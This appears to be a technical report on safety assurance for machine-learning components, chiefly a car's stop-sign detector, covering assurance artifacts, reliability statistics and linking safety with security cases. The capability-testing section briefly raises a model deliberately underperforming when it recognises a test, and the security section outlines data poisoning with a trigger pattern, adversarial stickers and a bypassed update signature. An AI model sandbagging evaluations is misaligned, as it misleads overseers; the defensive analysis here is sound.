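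A log entry stating that the team chose YOLO, a widely used object detector, records the decision but does not justify it. A justification would need to include the reasons YOLO suits the task, such as its results on distant signs.

The justification for the dataset in the road-sign example is too weak. The data requirements specify signs found on UK roads, but the images come from Germany. The team removes signs that the UK doesn't use, but this doesn't supply what the German images lack. UK give-way signs carry words, unlike German ones, which matters because confusing a stop sign with a give-way sign is one of the hazards in the case. German traffic also drives on the right, so most signs stand on the other side of the road. The justification needs UK test images or a good reason why these differences don't matter.

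### Model cards, dataset documentation and bills of materials

Published models often come with documents that resemble assurance artifacts. A model card describes a model's purpose, training data, evaluation, intended use and limitations. Dataset documentation describes where data came from and how people collected and labelled it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of software components. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also lists models, datasets and related items.

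| Document | Place in the hierarchy | What it leaves unargued |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Beside the model (V) and its development log (U) | That the reported scores predict behaviour in this car, on these roads |
| Dataset documentation | Beside the datasets (N, O, P) and the generation log (Q) | That the data is sufficient for this detector's requirements |
| SBOM | Beside the system description (C) and platform specification (EE) | That the listed components work safely together |
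| AIBOM | Across the links between model, datasets and software | That the entries are true and the model is fit for this use |

Ordinary SBOMs are the most mature of these. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners abroad updated the baseline in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) argues that SBOM standards omit important information about AI systems, such as the quality and history of their datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what an SBOM for AI should contain. TechInformed lists the guidance's seven groups of entries, which include models, datasets, security properties and performance indicators. Someone still has to argue that a performance figure listed there is high enough.

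An AIBOM helps with tracing mainly by linking a model to its data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording references to the datasets, descriptions of how developers transformed them, and cryptographic links to the model, without including the raw data. A hospital could then identify the patient scans used to build a model without publishing them. Whether an outsider can trust the record depends on who signed it and what the signer checked.

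In practice the entries are often missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The researchers used an open-source tool to generate an AIBOM for each model from the information its publisher had posted. The fields required by the file format were always present, but those on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often empty or poorly filled. The tool's score measures only whether information is present, so a false statement about training data could score as well as a true one. The study also doesn't cover publishers' private records. But a carmaker that downloads a typical public model shouldn't expect its AIBOM to fill the data branch of the hierarchy.

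### Checking the quality of test data

Test data needs its own justification, because wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. *Identifying and managing data quality requirements* (Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss, 2023) found that automated driving had no accepted process for defining data quality and testing it continuously. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) proposed a tool for part of the problem.

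The pyAC tool lets data scientists build their part of an assurance case in Python notebooks, documents that combine text with runnable code. It is meant to save them from learning the specialist software that safety engineers use. A claim in pyAC links to a "measure", such as finding wrong labels, and the measure links to a "blueprint" of steps for carrying it out. The completed blueprint records the versions of the model and data, so a reviewer can see which ones the evidence applies to.

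The tool's example requires test data that developers did not use to build the model, that represents the intended use, and that is correctly labelled. Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the label check on images of traffic signs. They use confident learning, which flags labels that a trained model's predictions suggest are wrong. A person then checks each flagged label and corrects it if necessary. The method would probably miss a mistake that the labellers made consistently, because the model would have learned it too.

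Although it has industrial co-authors, this work is a demonstration rather than a field study. It reports no trial with users and no measured improvement in test data, and its sample conclusion leaves the number of wrong labels blank. It shows that one notebook can hold a claim, the code that tests it and the result, but whether this produces better assurance cases had yet to be tested.

### Where teams have applied AMLAS

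The most useful independent trial is reported in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022). They built an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator, and published the software and its complete safety case. Although they deliberately kept the operating context simple, AMLAS still required 34 artifacts, including the patterns and completed arguments.

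Borg and colleagues also found weaknesses that the form of the case wouldn't have revealed. Simulated images were especially poor as negative examples, which teach a model what is not a pedestrian. Staff needed training to interpret object-detection scores. The formula for ranking candidate models contained important trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. Their case covers a simulated car and excludes deliberate attacks.

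Paterson and colleagues report several other applications:

- For the AI Clinician, a sepsis-treatment system, the hardest work was scoping and requirements, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to do together.
- For a wildfire alert system, the team organised a full argument around two hazards: missing a real fire and reporting a false one.
- A system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer revealed a new hazard during deployment. It could classify tissue correctly as cancerous but mark too little of it on the map shown to the doctor. The discovery sent the team back to the hazard analysis.

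AMLAS has also informed guidance for British defence and healthcare and for the car industry. These applications show that teams in different fields can use the method and that it can bring the right people into the discussion, but not that it prevents more accidents than another method. Paterson and colleagues describe the evidence as limited and list basic open questions, including how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the requirements on data.

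### Signs of a bad hierarchy

A reviewer can find some faults in an assurance case before reading any test reports. The most obvious is an unfilled placeholder, such as "{Rationale for the sufficiency of the operating scenarios}". A less obvious one is a placeholder replaced with "See test report", which doesn't give a rationale. Teams can also inherit gaps from the patterns they copy. The 2021 guidance leaves others to develop the claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the operational one, so a team that copies the pattern without adding to it has no support for that claim.

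Evidence that supports no claim is another warning sign. For example, a team might report how many of the network's artificial neurons its tests activated, although no requirement depends on that number. The report adds length to the case but no support for its claims. Evidence can also support the wrong claim. In the road-sign example, one requirement concerns the boxes that staff draw around partly hidden stop signs, but the supporting text describes their training in labelling partly hidden vehicles. This may be a slip in the paper, but in a real case a reviewer should ask for the correct training record.

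Version errors are easy to find if the records contain fingerprints of the files used. If test record 117 lists model 9c41 and the car runs model e07b, the tested file isn't the one in the car. The team may be able to show that the difference is harmless, but the fact that both files are called "release 4.2" isn't enough. Datasets need the same check because correcting their labels creates a new version, on which the same model may score differently.

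A program can catch most of these faults, but it would not catch the failed link between MLR1 and SR1, because every field is filled in and every version matches.

### Beyond supervised learning

AMLAS is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. Teams have already applied it beyond that scope, to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method more systematically. A system that learns by trial and error creates its data as it acts, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. The team then has to justify the simulator much as it would justify the images in a dataset.

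Generative models are harder to trace, because a carmaker that buys one usually has little access to the training data or the decisions behind it. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined this gap for language models that control vehicles in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. They tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken commands into driving instructions, using 30 commands for motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable ones took many seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

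The experiment was a small demonstration. Newer models may be faster, but that wouldn't restore the missing links to the training data. Feakins and colleagues propose an argument pattern that starts from delayed steering and covers how the carmaker selects, tests and monitors the model. They mark parts of it as incomplete, including the claim about a safety monitor, because they found no adequate solution.

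*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers models that drive a car using camera images and spoken or written instructions. One pattern supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the argument by driving situation, such as overtaking or reversing. The first covers a hazard that the road-sign case does not, a passenger who asks for something dangerous. The case study uses a simulator, and the patterns concern the car's behaviour, so they don't supply the missing training records either.

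A team that buys a general-purpose model can still carry out scoping, requirements, verification and deployment itself, but for the data and learning stages it has only the evidence the supplier discloses. Where that evidence falls short, the team should mark its claims about those stages as unsupported, and either narrow what it claims for the car or add controls that don't depend on the model.

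## Turning performance measurements into safety evidence

Even if test record 117 names the right model, images and requirement, the accountable owner may still be unsure whether the car is safe. The record contains a score, but the top claim is about how often the detector will report a stop sign too late, or not at all, on roads the testers never drove. To use the score as evidence for that claim, the team has to work out which errors are dangerous and how much a finite test can establish about them.

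### When an error becomes a safety failure

Some errors are more dangerous than others. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discuss an experiment with a traffic-light detector that also used satellite positioning and a map of known lights. The detector correctly identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres. Most of its errors were lights it failed to detect, and it rarely mistook red for green. A car whose map shows where to expect a light can treat an undetected light as red and stop, but this does not protect it when the detector reports a red light as green. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest one claim for overall detection and another for how often the detector confuses red with green.

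Whether an error causes harm also depends on the rest of the system. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), a model's error becomes a safety failure only if later processing doesn't compensate for it and the system then acts unsafely. The decision software can compensate if the model misses a stop sign in one frame, but not if the model keeps missing it until the car reaches the junction. A safety requirement may therefore limit the number of consecutive errors as well as their average rate.

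A second camera can catch errors too. If two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles and their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If heavy rain makes both fail at once, the figure could be as high as 15%. The team needs evidence of independence before it multiplies the two rates.

The surrounding system can also make an error worse. If the detector reports a false stop sign in a single frame and the database of nearby objects stores it, the car may brake on an open road even after the detector has corrected itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, describes early perception errors that pass through several later steps and become apparent only after a robot has touched something.

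Engineers can trace these effects with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Dong and colleagues built one for an underwater inspection robot, in which a misclassified object could lead the robot too close to a pipeline or cable. Engineers can work down the tree from the accident rate the owner will tolerate to calculate how often the classifier may be wrong.

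### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the owner tightens the detector's limit to one failure in 10,000 sign encounters. A failure is a sign that the detector misses, reports too late or puts in the wrong place. If the true probability of failure is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

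```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get a bound of 1/10,000, the testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. With one stop sign every two miles, that means about 60,000 miles of driving. The earlier limit of one in 5,000 would require half as much driving.

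The 95% describes the test. A detector with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 encounters would still get through 30,000 without a failure about one time in 20. The result does not mean this detector has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

Good detectors often fail this test. One that is twice as good as the limit, with one failure in 20,000 encounters, has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a detector would have to be about 28 times better than the limit. Allowing one failure raises the required number of encounters to about 47,000, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The team must choose one of these plans before testing starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad detector extra chances to pass. If engineers retrain the detector to fix a failure, they have a new detector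 and must restart the count of encounters from zero. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that results from earlier versions of a learned component can support a reliability claim about a new one.

Evidence gathered before the road test can shorten it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessors who can justify only a limited statement about a system before testing. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the detector fails no more than once in 100,000 encounters. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. Here, that distribution puts 90% of the assessor's belief on a failure rate of one in 100,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above the limit of one in 10,000. About 8,300 encounters without a failure then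 give 95% confidence that the detector meets the limit. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs about 57,000, almost twice as many as under the rule of three. The shorter test is legitimate only if the earlier evidence justifies the 90% confidence.

### Frames that are not independent

As an illustration, suppose a tester reports 30,000 failure-free frames instead of 30,000 failure-free encounters. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the camera records roughly 90 frames as the car goes from 80 to 40 metres from a sign. The 30,000 frames therefore come from only about 333 encounters, and all the frames in an encounter show the same sign in the same weather.

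Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. When observations come in groups of m and any two in a group have correlation r, the number of independent observations they are worth is:

```
effective trials = frames / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
                 = 30,000 / (1 + 89 × 0.5)
                 = 30,000 / 45.5
                 ≈ 660
```

With 660 trials, the upper bound is about 0.45%, or one failure in 220, instead of one in 10,000. This bound is only a rough guide, because statisticians derived the formula for averages and a test without failures provides no data for estimating the correlation between failures. The bound is also a rate per frame, while the claim is about encounters. Counting each approach to a sign as one trial is safer. The 333 approaches then bound the failure rate at about 0.9%, and the testers need 2.7 million frames to reach 30,000 encounters.

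Detectors tend to miss the same object repeatedly. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a system tracking pedestrians in a public set of test videos missed about 24% of the individual appearances of people and mostly lost track of 22% of the people. If its misses had been independent, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive frames would have been less than one in a million. A carmaker therefore can't assume that a detector that misses a sign once will find it in the next frame.

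Separate encounters can be correlated too, for instance if testers pass the same sign every morning. Salako and Zhao note that failures can be correlated because the inputs that cause them occur close together, because a failure corrupts the software's internal state, or because conditions become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. In an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that ignoring even the slightest correlation could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

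Salako and Zhao's statistical model has one probability for failure in general and another for failure immediately after a failure. If the second is close to 1, failures come in long runs, and so do successes. A system that fails 1% of the time could then pass a test of almost any length about 99% of the time, because the test would probably fall within a run of successes.

This helps explain two surprising results in Salako and Zhao's analysis. If assessors don't have enough confidence in a system before testing, a growing record without failures can eventually lower their confidence, because the record looks more and more like one long lucky run. In some scenarios, a test with a few failures justifies more confidence than one with none, because isolated failures are evidence that the system recovers. Salako and Zhao also identify cases where assuming independence does no harm, so an assessor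 should check how much the assumption affects the result before rejecting the test.

### Tests that do not match use

Suppose the testers have 30,000 independent encounters, but only 2% of them were at night, while 20% of the car's driving will be at night. With no failures in those 600 night encounters, the testers can conclude only that the night failure rate is below about 3/600, or 0.5%. If the detector never failed by day but failed at that rate by night, it would fail in 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.1% of all encounters. This is one in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though the test as a whole appeared to meet it.

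If the testers raise the night share to 20%, the overall bound holds again for that mix of driving. But the 6,000 night encounters would bound the night rate only at one in 2,000. To claim that the detector meets the limit at night, the testers would need 30,000 night encounters.

A detector's performance can depend on location as much as on lighting. Without the map, the traffic-light detector that Bloomfield and colleagues discuss had an average precision of 0.85 on test images from Germany but only 0.51 on images from the United States.

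### Weighting failures by operational use

The calculation for day and night used two conditions. A reliability model by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, applies the same idea to thousands of small regions, or cells, of possible inputs. An **operational profile** is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. The model estimates the probability that the classifier will get the next input wrong:

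```
overall failure rate = sum over all cells of
    (probability that an input falls in the cell
     × failure rate within the cell)
```

Dong and colleagues extended the model to images and set out the calculation in four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. Images with different correct labels usually lie at least some minimum distance apart, so a cell smaller than that distance should have a single correct label.
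2. Estimate the probability of each cell from a sample of operational data.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add the results, and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

Ordinary accuracy testing omits the third step, because it checks only the images in the test set and not slightly different versions of them.

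Dong and colleagues first applied the model to points on a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The failure rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when they weighted the cells by use. Weighting raised the rate because most errors occurred near the border between the classes, where the points were also densest.

The ordinary test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues see this kind of gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes. That explanation is incomplete, because if the test points came from the operational profile, their error rate would estimate the same quantity. A likely cause is that, in cells with no data, the method takes the classifier's own majority prediction as the correct label, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell appears to make no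 errors in it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

The published upper bound of 0.49% also doesn't match the reported variance. The method adds about two standard deviations to the estimate. The reported variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.88%. The figures agree only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations. A reviewer who finds a bound this close to the estimate should redo the arithmetic.

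The input space for images has too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells. For handwritten digits, the failure rate weighted by the operational profile was much lower than the unweighted rate. For small colour photographs, the two rates were closer because the estimated profile was flatter.

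Dong and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, including stop signs. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered images, had made their other classifiers more reliable. On the robot, it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that a loss this large can outweigh the gain in robustness. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers who ignore the operational profile may use their testing budget on altered images that the system will rarely encounter. This advice is sound for accidental failures, but an attacker can choose those rare images on purpose.

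The reliability model depends on seven assumptions. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the stop-sign detector.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the detector |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates images with different correct labels, and the data reveals it | A dirty stop sign may look almost the same as a dirty give-way sign |
| The data represents future use | The sample contains too few night images |
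| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | The team overestimated the minimum distance and made the cells too large |
| The classifier does better than guessing in every cell | It misreads every sign with the sun behind it |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Real changes in light follow patterns that random changes to pixels do not |
| Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent | One gap in the operational data distorts the estimates for many cells |
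| For images, the main uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimate of future use is itself poor |

The model covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave object location, detection timing and tracking across frames to future work, so an assessor can't use the model to show that the detector reports a sign before the car is within 40 metres. The model can still provide a starting level of confidence for a road test, which is one of the uses they propose. Given the problems with the empty cells and the published bounds, an assessor should not replace that test with the model's estimate.

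### Uncertainty that the statistics leave out

A carmaker can never fully describe the inputs its cars will meet, so any failure rate it measures is an approximation. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call the difference between the estimated and actual rates the "assurance gap". They sort the uncertainty behind it into four levels, using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the detector, the levels are as follows:

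- Level 1 is chance. Two cars with the same detector will have different numbers of failures.
- Level 2 is the statistical confidence in an estimate, such as the 95% bound from 30,000 encounters.
- Level 3 is the completeness and relevance of the evidence. Too few night encounters and wrong labels belong here.
- Level 4 is knowledge of what causes the failures. The team may not know that low sun matters, and so may never have recorded the sun's position.

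More testing of the same kind mainly reduces uncertainty at level 2. Another 300,000 encounters on dry roads at midday would tighten the bound but provide no evidence about performance in low sun. At levels 3 and 4, the argument increasingly relies on judgement, for example about whether the list of driving conditions is complete.

Burton and Herd apply the scale to a system that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so uncertainty remains at level 4. They suggest changing the requirement so that the car detects every obstacle, human or not. The developer can also restrict where the car drives and keep collecting observations after release. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs helps less than one might expect, because developers must test it on inputs that are rare and hard to define.

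The paper concludes that a safety argument needs both statistics and reasons to believe the assumptions behind them. It is theoretical and gives no way to calculate the size of the remaining gap or to decide when it is small enough. It is most useful for finding the right remedy, since a team with a problem at level 4 shouldn't respond with more of the same tests.

### When a low score is the safety evidence

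A high score supports the safety claim for the stop-sign detector, but when the concern is a dangerous capability, a low score supports it. An **inability argument** is an argument that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it cannot perform a task the harm requires. Lee and colleagues cite a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills.

The developer specifies the harmful act and chooses test tasks to stand in for it. Testers try to get the model to perform those tasks. If it fails despite their best efforts, the developer infers that it would also fail at the harmful act. This inference holds only if the test tasks are no harder than the harmful act, since a model that fails harder tasks might still manage the act itself.

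Weak testing favours the developer in a capability test, because the developer wants a low score. The team has a strong reason to find a bug in the test software if it lowers the sign detector's score, but less reason if it lowers the score in a capability test. Unclear instructions, missing tools, a short time limit and too few attempts also lower the score. These faults can go unnoticed without any dishonesty, because people tend to stop looking once a result matches what they hoped for.

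The rule of three shows how little a few failed attempts prove. If a model fails at a task 50 times out of 50, the upper bound on its success rate is about 5.8% per attempt. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success could then have up to a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a success rate of no more than about one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 failed attempts to establish, as many trials as the detector needed. These numbers are illustrative, but the difference between one attempt and many applies to any attacker who can easily retry.

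Even 30,000 attempts cover only the methods the testers used. A different prompt set-up, or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), might produce a success. Lee and colleagues also note that some unexpected behaviours appear only when testers imitate real deployment. Repeating a poor prompt thousands of times gives a more precise estimate of that prompt's success rate, but it doesn't show what a better prompt could achieve.

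When a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, a reviewer should ask for evidence that the test could have detected that capability. The testers can run the same set-up on a model known to have it, or on easier tasks that the model should pass. They should have at least the tools, time and skill of the attacker described in the claim. If the success rate was still rising when they stopped improving their prompts, they haven't found the model's limit. They also need to read the records of failed attempts, since a refusal or a crashed tool does not show inability. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out, because the model might recognise that it is being tested. If the model succeeds, the developer can no longer argue inability and has to argue instead that its controls will prevent the harm.

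### Comparison when nobody knows the right answer

All the calculations above require someone to recognise a failure, but some systems have no agreed correct answer to check against. Lee and colleagues study an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, where nobody can look up the true quality of a bid. Developers in this position often claim that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, or they use a substitute for the correct answer, such as expert consensus.

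If the AI and officials agree on 90% of bids, the agreement rate alone doesn't show who was right about the other 10%, and both may be wrong on some of the bids where they agree. A better method is to have experts judge the disagreements without knowing which assessment came from the AI.

Suppose the AI and the officials disagree on 100 of 1,000 bids, and the experts prefer the AI's assessment in 55 cases. That is too close to an even split to show that the AI is better. At 95% confidence, the AI could still do worse than the officials by about six bids per 1,000. Whether that counts as "no worse" depends on a margin that the owner must set before seeing the results. If the owner had decided to tolerate ten bids per 1,000, the AI would pass. The experts see only the disagreements, so this method doesn't reveal mistakes that the AI and the officials share, such as a common bias towards large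 firms.

Some regulators already accept comparisons with existing systems as a basis for approval. Dong and colleagues cite a French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a similar American rule for medical devices. For their underwater robot, they proposed the performance of human divers and remote operators as the standard, but found little data on it. They advise companies to start collecting such data before the robots replace the people.

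There is plenty of data for cars, but it is hard to compare. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the best manufacturer testing self-driving cars in California in 2019 had 76 disengagements (when the automation gave up control or the human driver took over) per million miles. They estimate that ordinary American cars had 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. But simulations by Google's self-driving project suggested that only about one in five driver-initiated disengagements would have ended in a crash. Manufacturers also tested on different kinds of road and differed in which takeovers they reported.

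Even the human baseline is uncertain, because the same report elsewhere gives a crash rate of about 2 per million miles for conventional vehicles. A self-driving car with 3 crashes per million miles would be more dangerous than human drivers by that figure but safer by the other. The owner therefore has to decide which drivers and roads to use for comparison, and count crashes the same way for the self-driving car and the human drivers.

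## Joining the security argument to the safety argument

Every failure rate in those calculations holds only if the car meets signs in the conditions that roads and weather normally produce, and an attacker can change those conditions. Suppose the detector misses one stop sign in 10,000 encounters, and an attacker finds a pattern of stickers that makes it miss a sign nine times out of ten. No sign in the road test carried the stickers, so 30,000 encounters without a failure provide no evidence of how the detector handles them. If the attacker puts them on a sign that 1,000 of the company's cars pass each day, the expected misses at that junction rise from one every ten days to 900 a day. The cars also fail together because they all run the same model.

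Nobody has a sound figure for the probability of an attack, so engineers cannot multiply it by the stickers' success rate to get a combined failure rate. Gallina, Montecchi and colleagues point out in *Multi-concern Dependability-centered Assurance via Qualitative and Quantitative Co-analysis* that engineers can estimate a car's exposure to a hazardous event but not to an attack. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers rate how feasible an attack is in words instead of probabilities. The case therefore needs separate evidence about what an attacker could do.

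### Four attacks on the detector

The stickers defeat the claim that the detector misses at most one stop sign in 5,000 approaches, if that claim covers altered signs. If its context excludes attacks, the claim still holds, but the car still enters the junction, so the claim about the whole car fails. An attack test report would support a defence. It should list the alterations the testers tried, what they knew about the model, how long they spent, how often they succeeded and the fingerprint of the model file. Even a good report covers only attackers whose methods and effort are similar to the testers'.

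An attacker can also feed false images into the camera's connection to the car without touching the sign. Gallina and colleagues traced such an attack through a model of an automated car with four cameras. In the model, nothing checked the integrity of the video, so the false images reached the car's computer, which sent wrong commands to the engine and steering, and the car went out of control. Tests with stickers don't cover this attack. Defending against it requires a design that authenticates the images and a test report on that authentication.

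Other attacks happen before the model exists. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. For example, a dishonest labeller could add 50 pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them, labelled as give-way signs. The trained detector might read ordinary stop signs correctly, pass verification, and then misread any stop sign with a yellow square. This defeats the claim that the data is sufficient to develop the model, and it means that good test results no longer show that the detector will behave safely on the road.

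Checking labels gives limited protection. If the 50 pictures are among 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A fingerprint of the dataset shows only that nobody has changed it since the team computed the fingerprint. The defence therefore also needs provenance records that name who supplied and labelled each batch and who could alter it, so that the team can get the less trusted batches relabelled.

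An attacker who can change a car's software doesn't need to fool the model. *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*; Zhao, 2026) describes an attacker who bypasses the signature check on a wireless update and installs software with a different perception threshold. The attacker could also replace the model file. Either change defeats the claim that the installed detector meets its requirements, because the tests were run on different software. If only the threshold changes, the model file's fingerprint still matches, so the signature has to cover the settings too. The supporting artifacts are a test report on the signature check, a record of who controls the signing keys, and a log of the fingerprints that the car computes at start-up.

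### One word for two kinds of evidence

Chinese engineers translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*, and Zhao uses the update attack to illustrate how this could mislead reviewers. In the example, a safety case claims that the car has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario its makers identified. If the review papers describe the bypassed signature as an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never request a threat model, signature test results or evidence about supply-chain controls.

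The missing items differ in kind from the usual safety evidence. Zhao lists hazard coverage and failure rates as typical safety evidence, and threat coverage, blocked attack paths and vulnerability handling as typical security evidence. The proposed remedy is to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, an existing Chinese word for protective security, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names.

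The argument is plausible, but Zhao offers no study of reviews in which the shared word caused an omission. Having separate words for safety and security is not enough to prevent omissions. In the English-language example, the robot passed separate safety and security reviews, although neither covered doctored sensor inputs. In any language, a reviewer can note beside each defeater what kind of evidence would answer it.

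### One case or two linked cases

A carmaker could have one team analyse accidents and attacks together and write a single case. Gallina and colleagues demonstrate the joint analysis. Engineers describe the car's components once and specify how each can fail, through a fault or an attack. Software traces the effects through the car and can produce one fault tree covering both faults and attacks, so nobody has to remember to pass findings to another team. The car in their example is hypothetical, so the work doesn't show how well the method works in a full development project. A joint analysis also needn't lead to a single case. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, requires a safety case, and ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case.

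Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against fully unifying safety and security assurance. Joint workshops need competent people from both fields, but security teams are often too small to attend every meeting. Several major security patches may arrive in less time than it takes to repeat a joint analysis. Safety engineers also value a transparent argument, while security engineers may hide details because an argument that sets out a system's weaknesses is useful to an attacker. Johnson and Kelly also reject a single risk score because it would discard too much information about uncertainty.

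Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, compare safety and security standards and find four mismatches:

- Safety standards are conservative about risk, while security teams often balance risk against benefits.
- Safety engineers can seek rigorous evidence about a whole system in a bounded environment. Security engineers find this easier for single components.
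- Safety engineers expect a case to stay valid until a major change, but new vulnerabilities can upset a security case at any time.
- Extra components can help safety and harm security. A second camera gives the car a backup and gives an attacker another way in.

These are good reasons to keep two groups of experts and two arguments, but weaker reasons to avoid joint analysis, which the teams can still use for particular questions.

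### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Johnson and Kelly's alternative is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). The teams keep separate processes but exchange information at agreed moments, called synchronisation points. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), applies the framework's five steps to a portable insulin pump.

1. The teams agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points. They can keep separate definitions of likelihood, because safety engineers may have failure records from similar devices while security engineers must judge whether someone will attack. A security guide for medical devices sets three synchronisation points, which Johnson treats as a minimum.
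2. Each team models its own process, including the information that each task needs, and records any gaps.
3. Each team builds its own argument and links its artifacts to the claims. The pump's safety argument includes the claim that its makers have adequately mitigated commands to deliver too much insulin. A fault tree supports this claim.
4. The teams link artifacts across the two arguments. The fault tree contains the event "malicious issuing of commands". Johnson connects it to the matching point in an attack-defence tree, a diagram of an attacker's possible routes and the measures that block them.
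5. When something changes, the teams update the artifacts and follow the links to find the claims it affects.

The case study then uses three vulnerabilities that became public in October 2016 in a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping. The pump communicated without encryption, its pairing with the remote control was weak, and it couldn't detect when an attacker recorded a genuine command and sent it again. The missing encryption and weak pairing open new routes through the attack-defence tree that bypass the measures meant to block malicious wireless commands. Without studying the radio protocol, a safety engineer can follow the link from there to the fault tree and then to the claim about excess insulin, and see that the claim has lost its support. People still have to decide whether to recall the pump.

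Johnson also considers a pump in which a learned model sets the doses. An attacker who wanted to steal intellectual property might replay commands to study the model and copy it, and the patient could receive too much insulin as a side effect. A security team that classed this attack as a confidentiality problem might not think to tell the safety team, unless a synchronisation point required it to.

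Johnson assembled the example from published analyses and publicly known vulnerabilities. It shows that a link can carry a change from one argument to the other, but not that a working team would have drawn the right links in advance. The fault tree also happened to include malicious commands, and the security team would have had nothing to link to if the tree had listed only component failures.

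A second case study, by Johnson and colleagues, applies the linking step to 27 requirements from IEC 61508, a general safety standard, and 21 from Common Criteria, a security standard. They sorted the requirements into seven types, grouping, for example, the safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum time with the security requirement for priority of service. They then built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how a change in one probability affects others. An engineer enters which class of security requirements has failed, and the network estimates the probability that safety requirements on timing, failure behaviour or communication have failed too. The links are based on expert judgement, and the network doesn't represent time. Johnson and colleagues accept that only a full industrial trial would show whether the framework handles all four mismatches.

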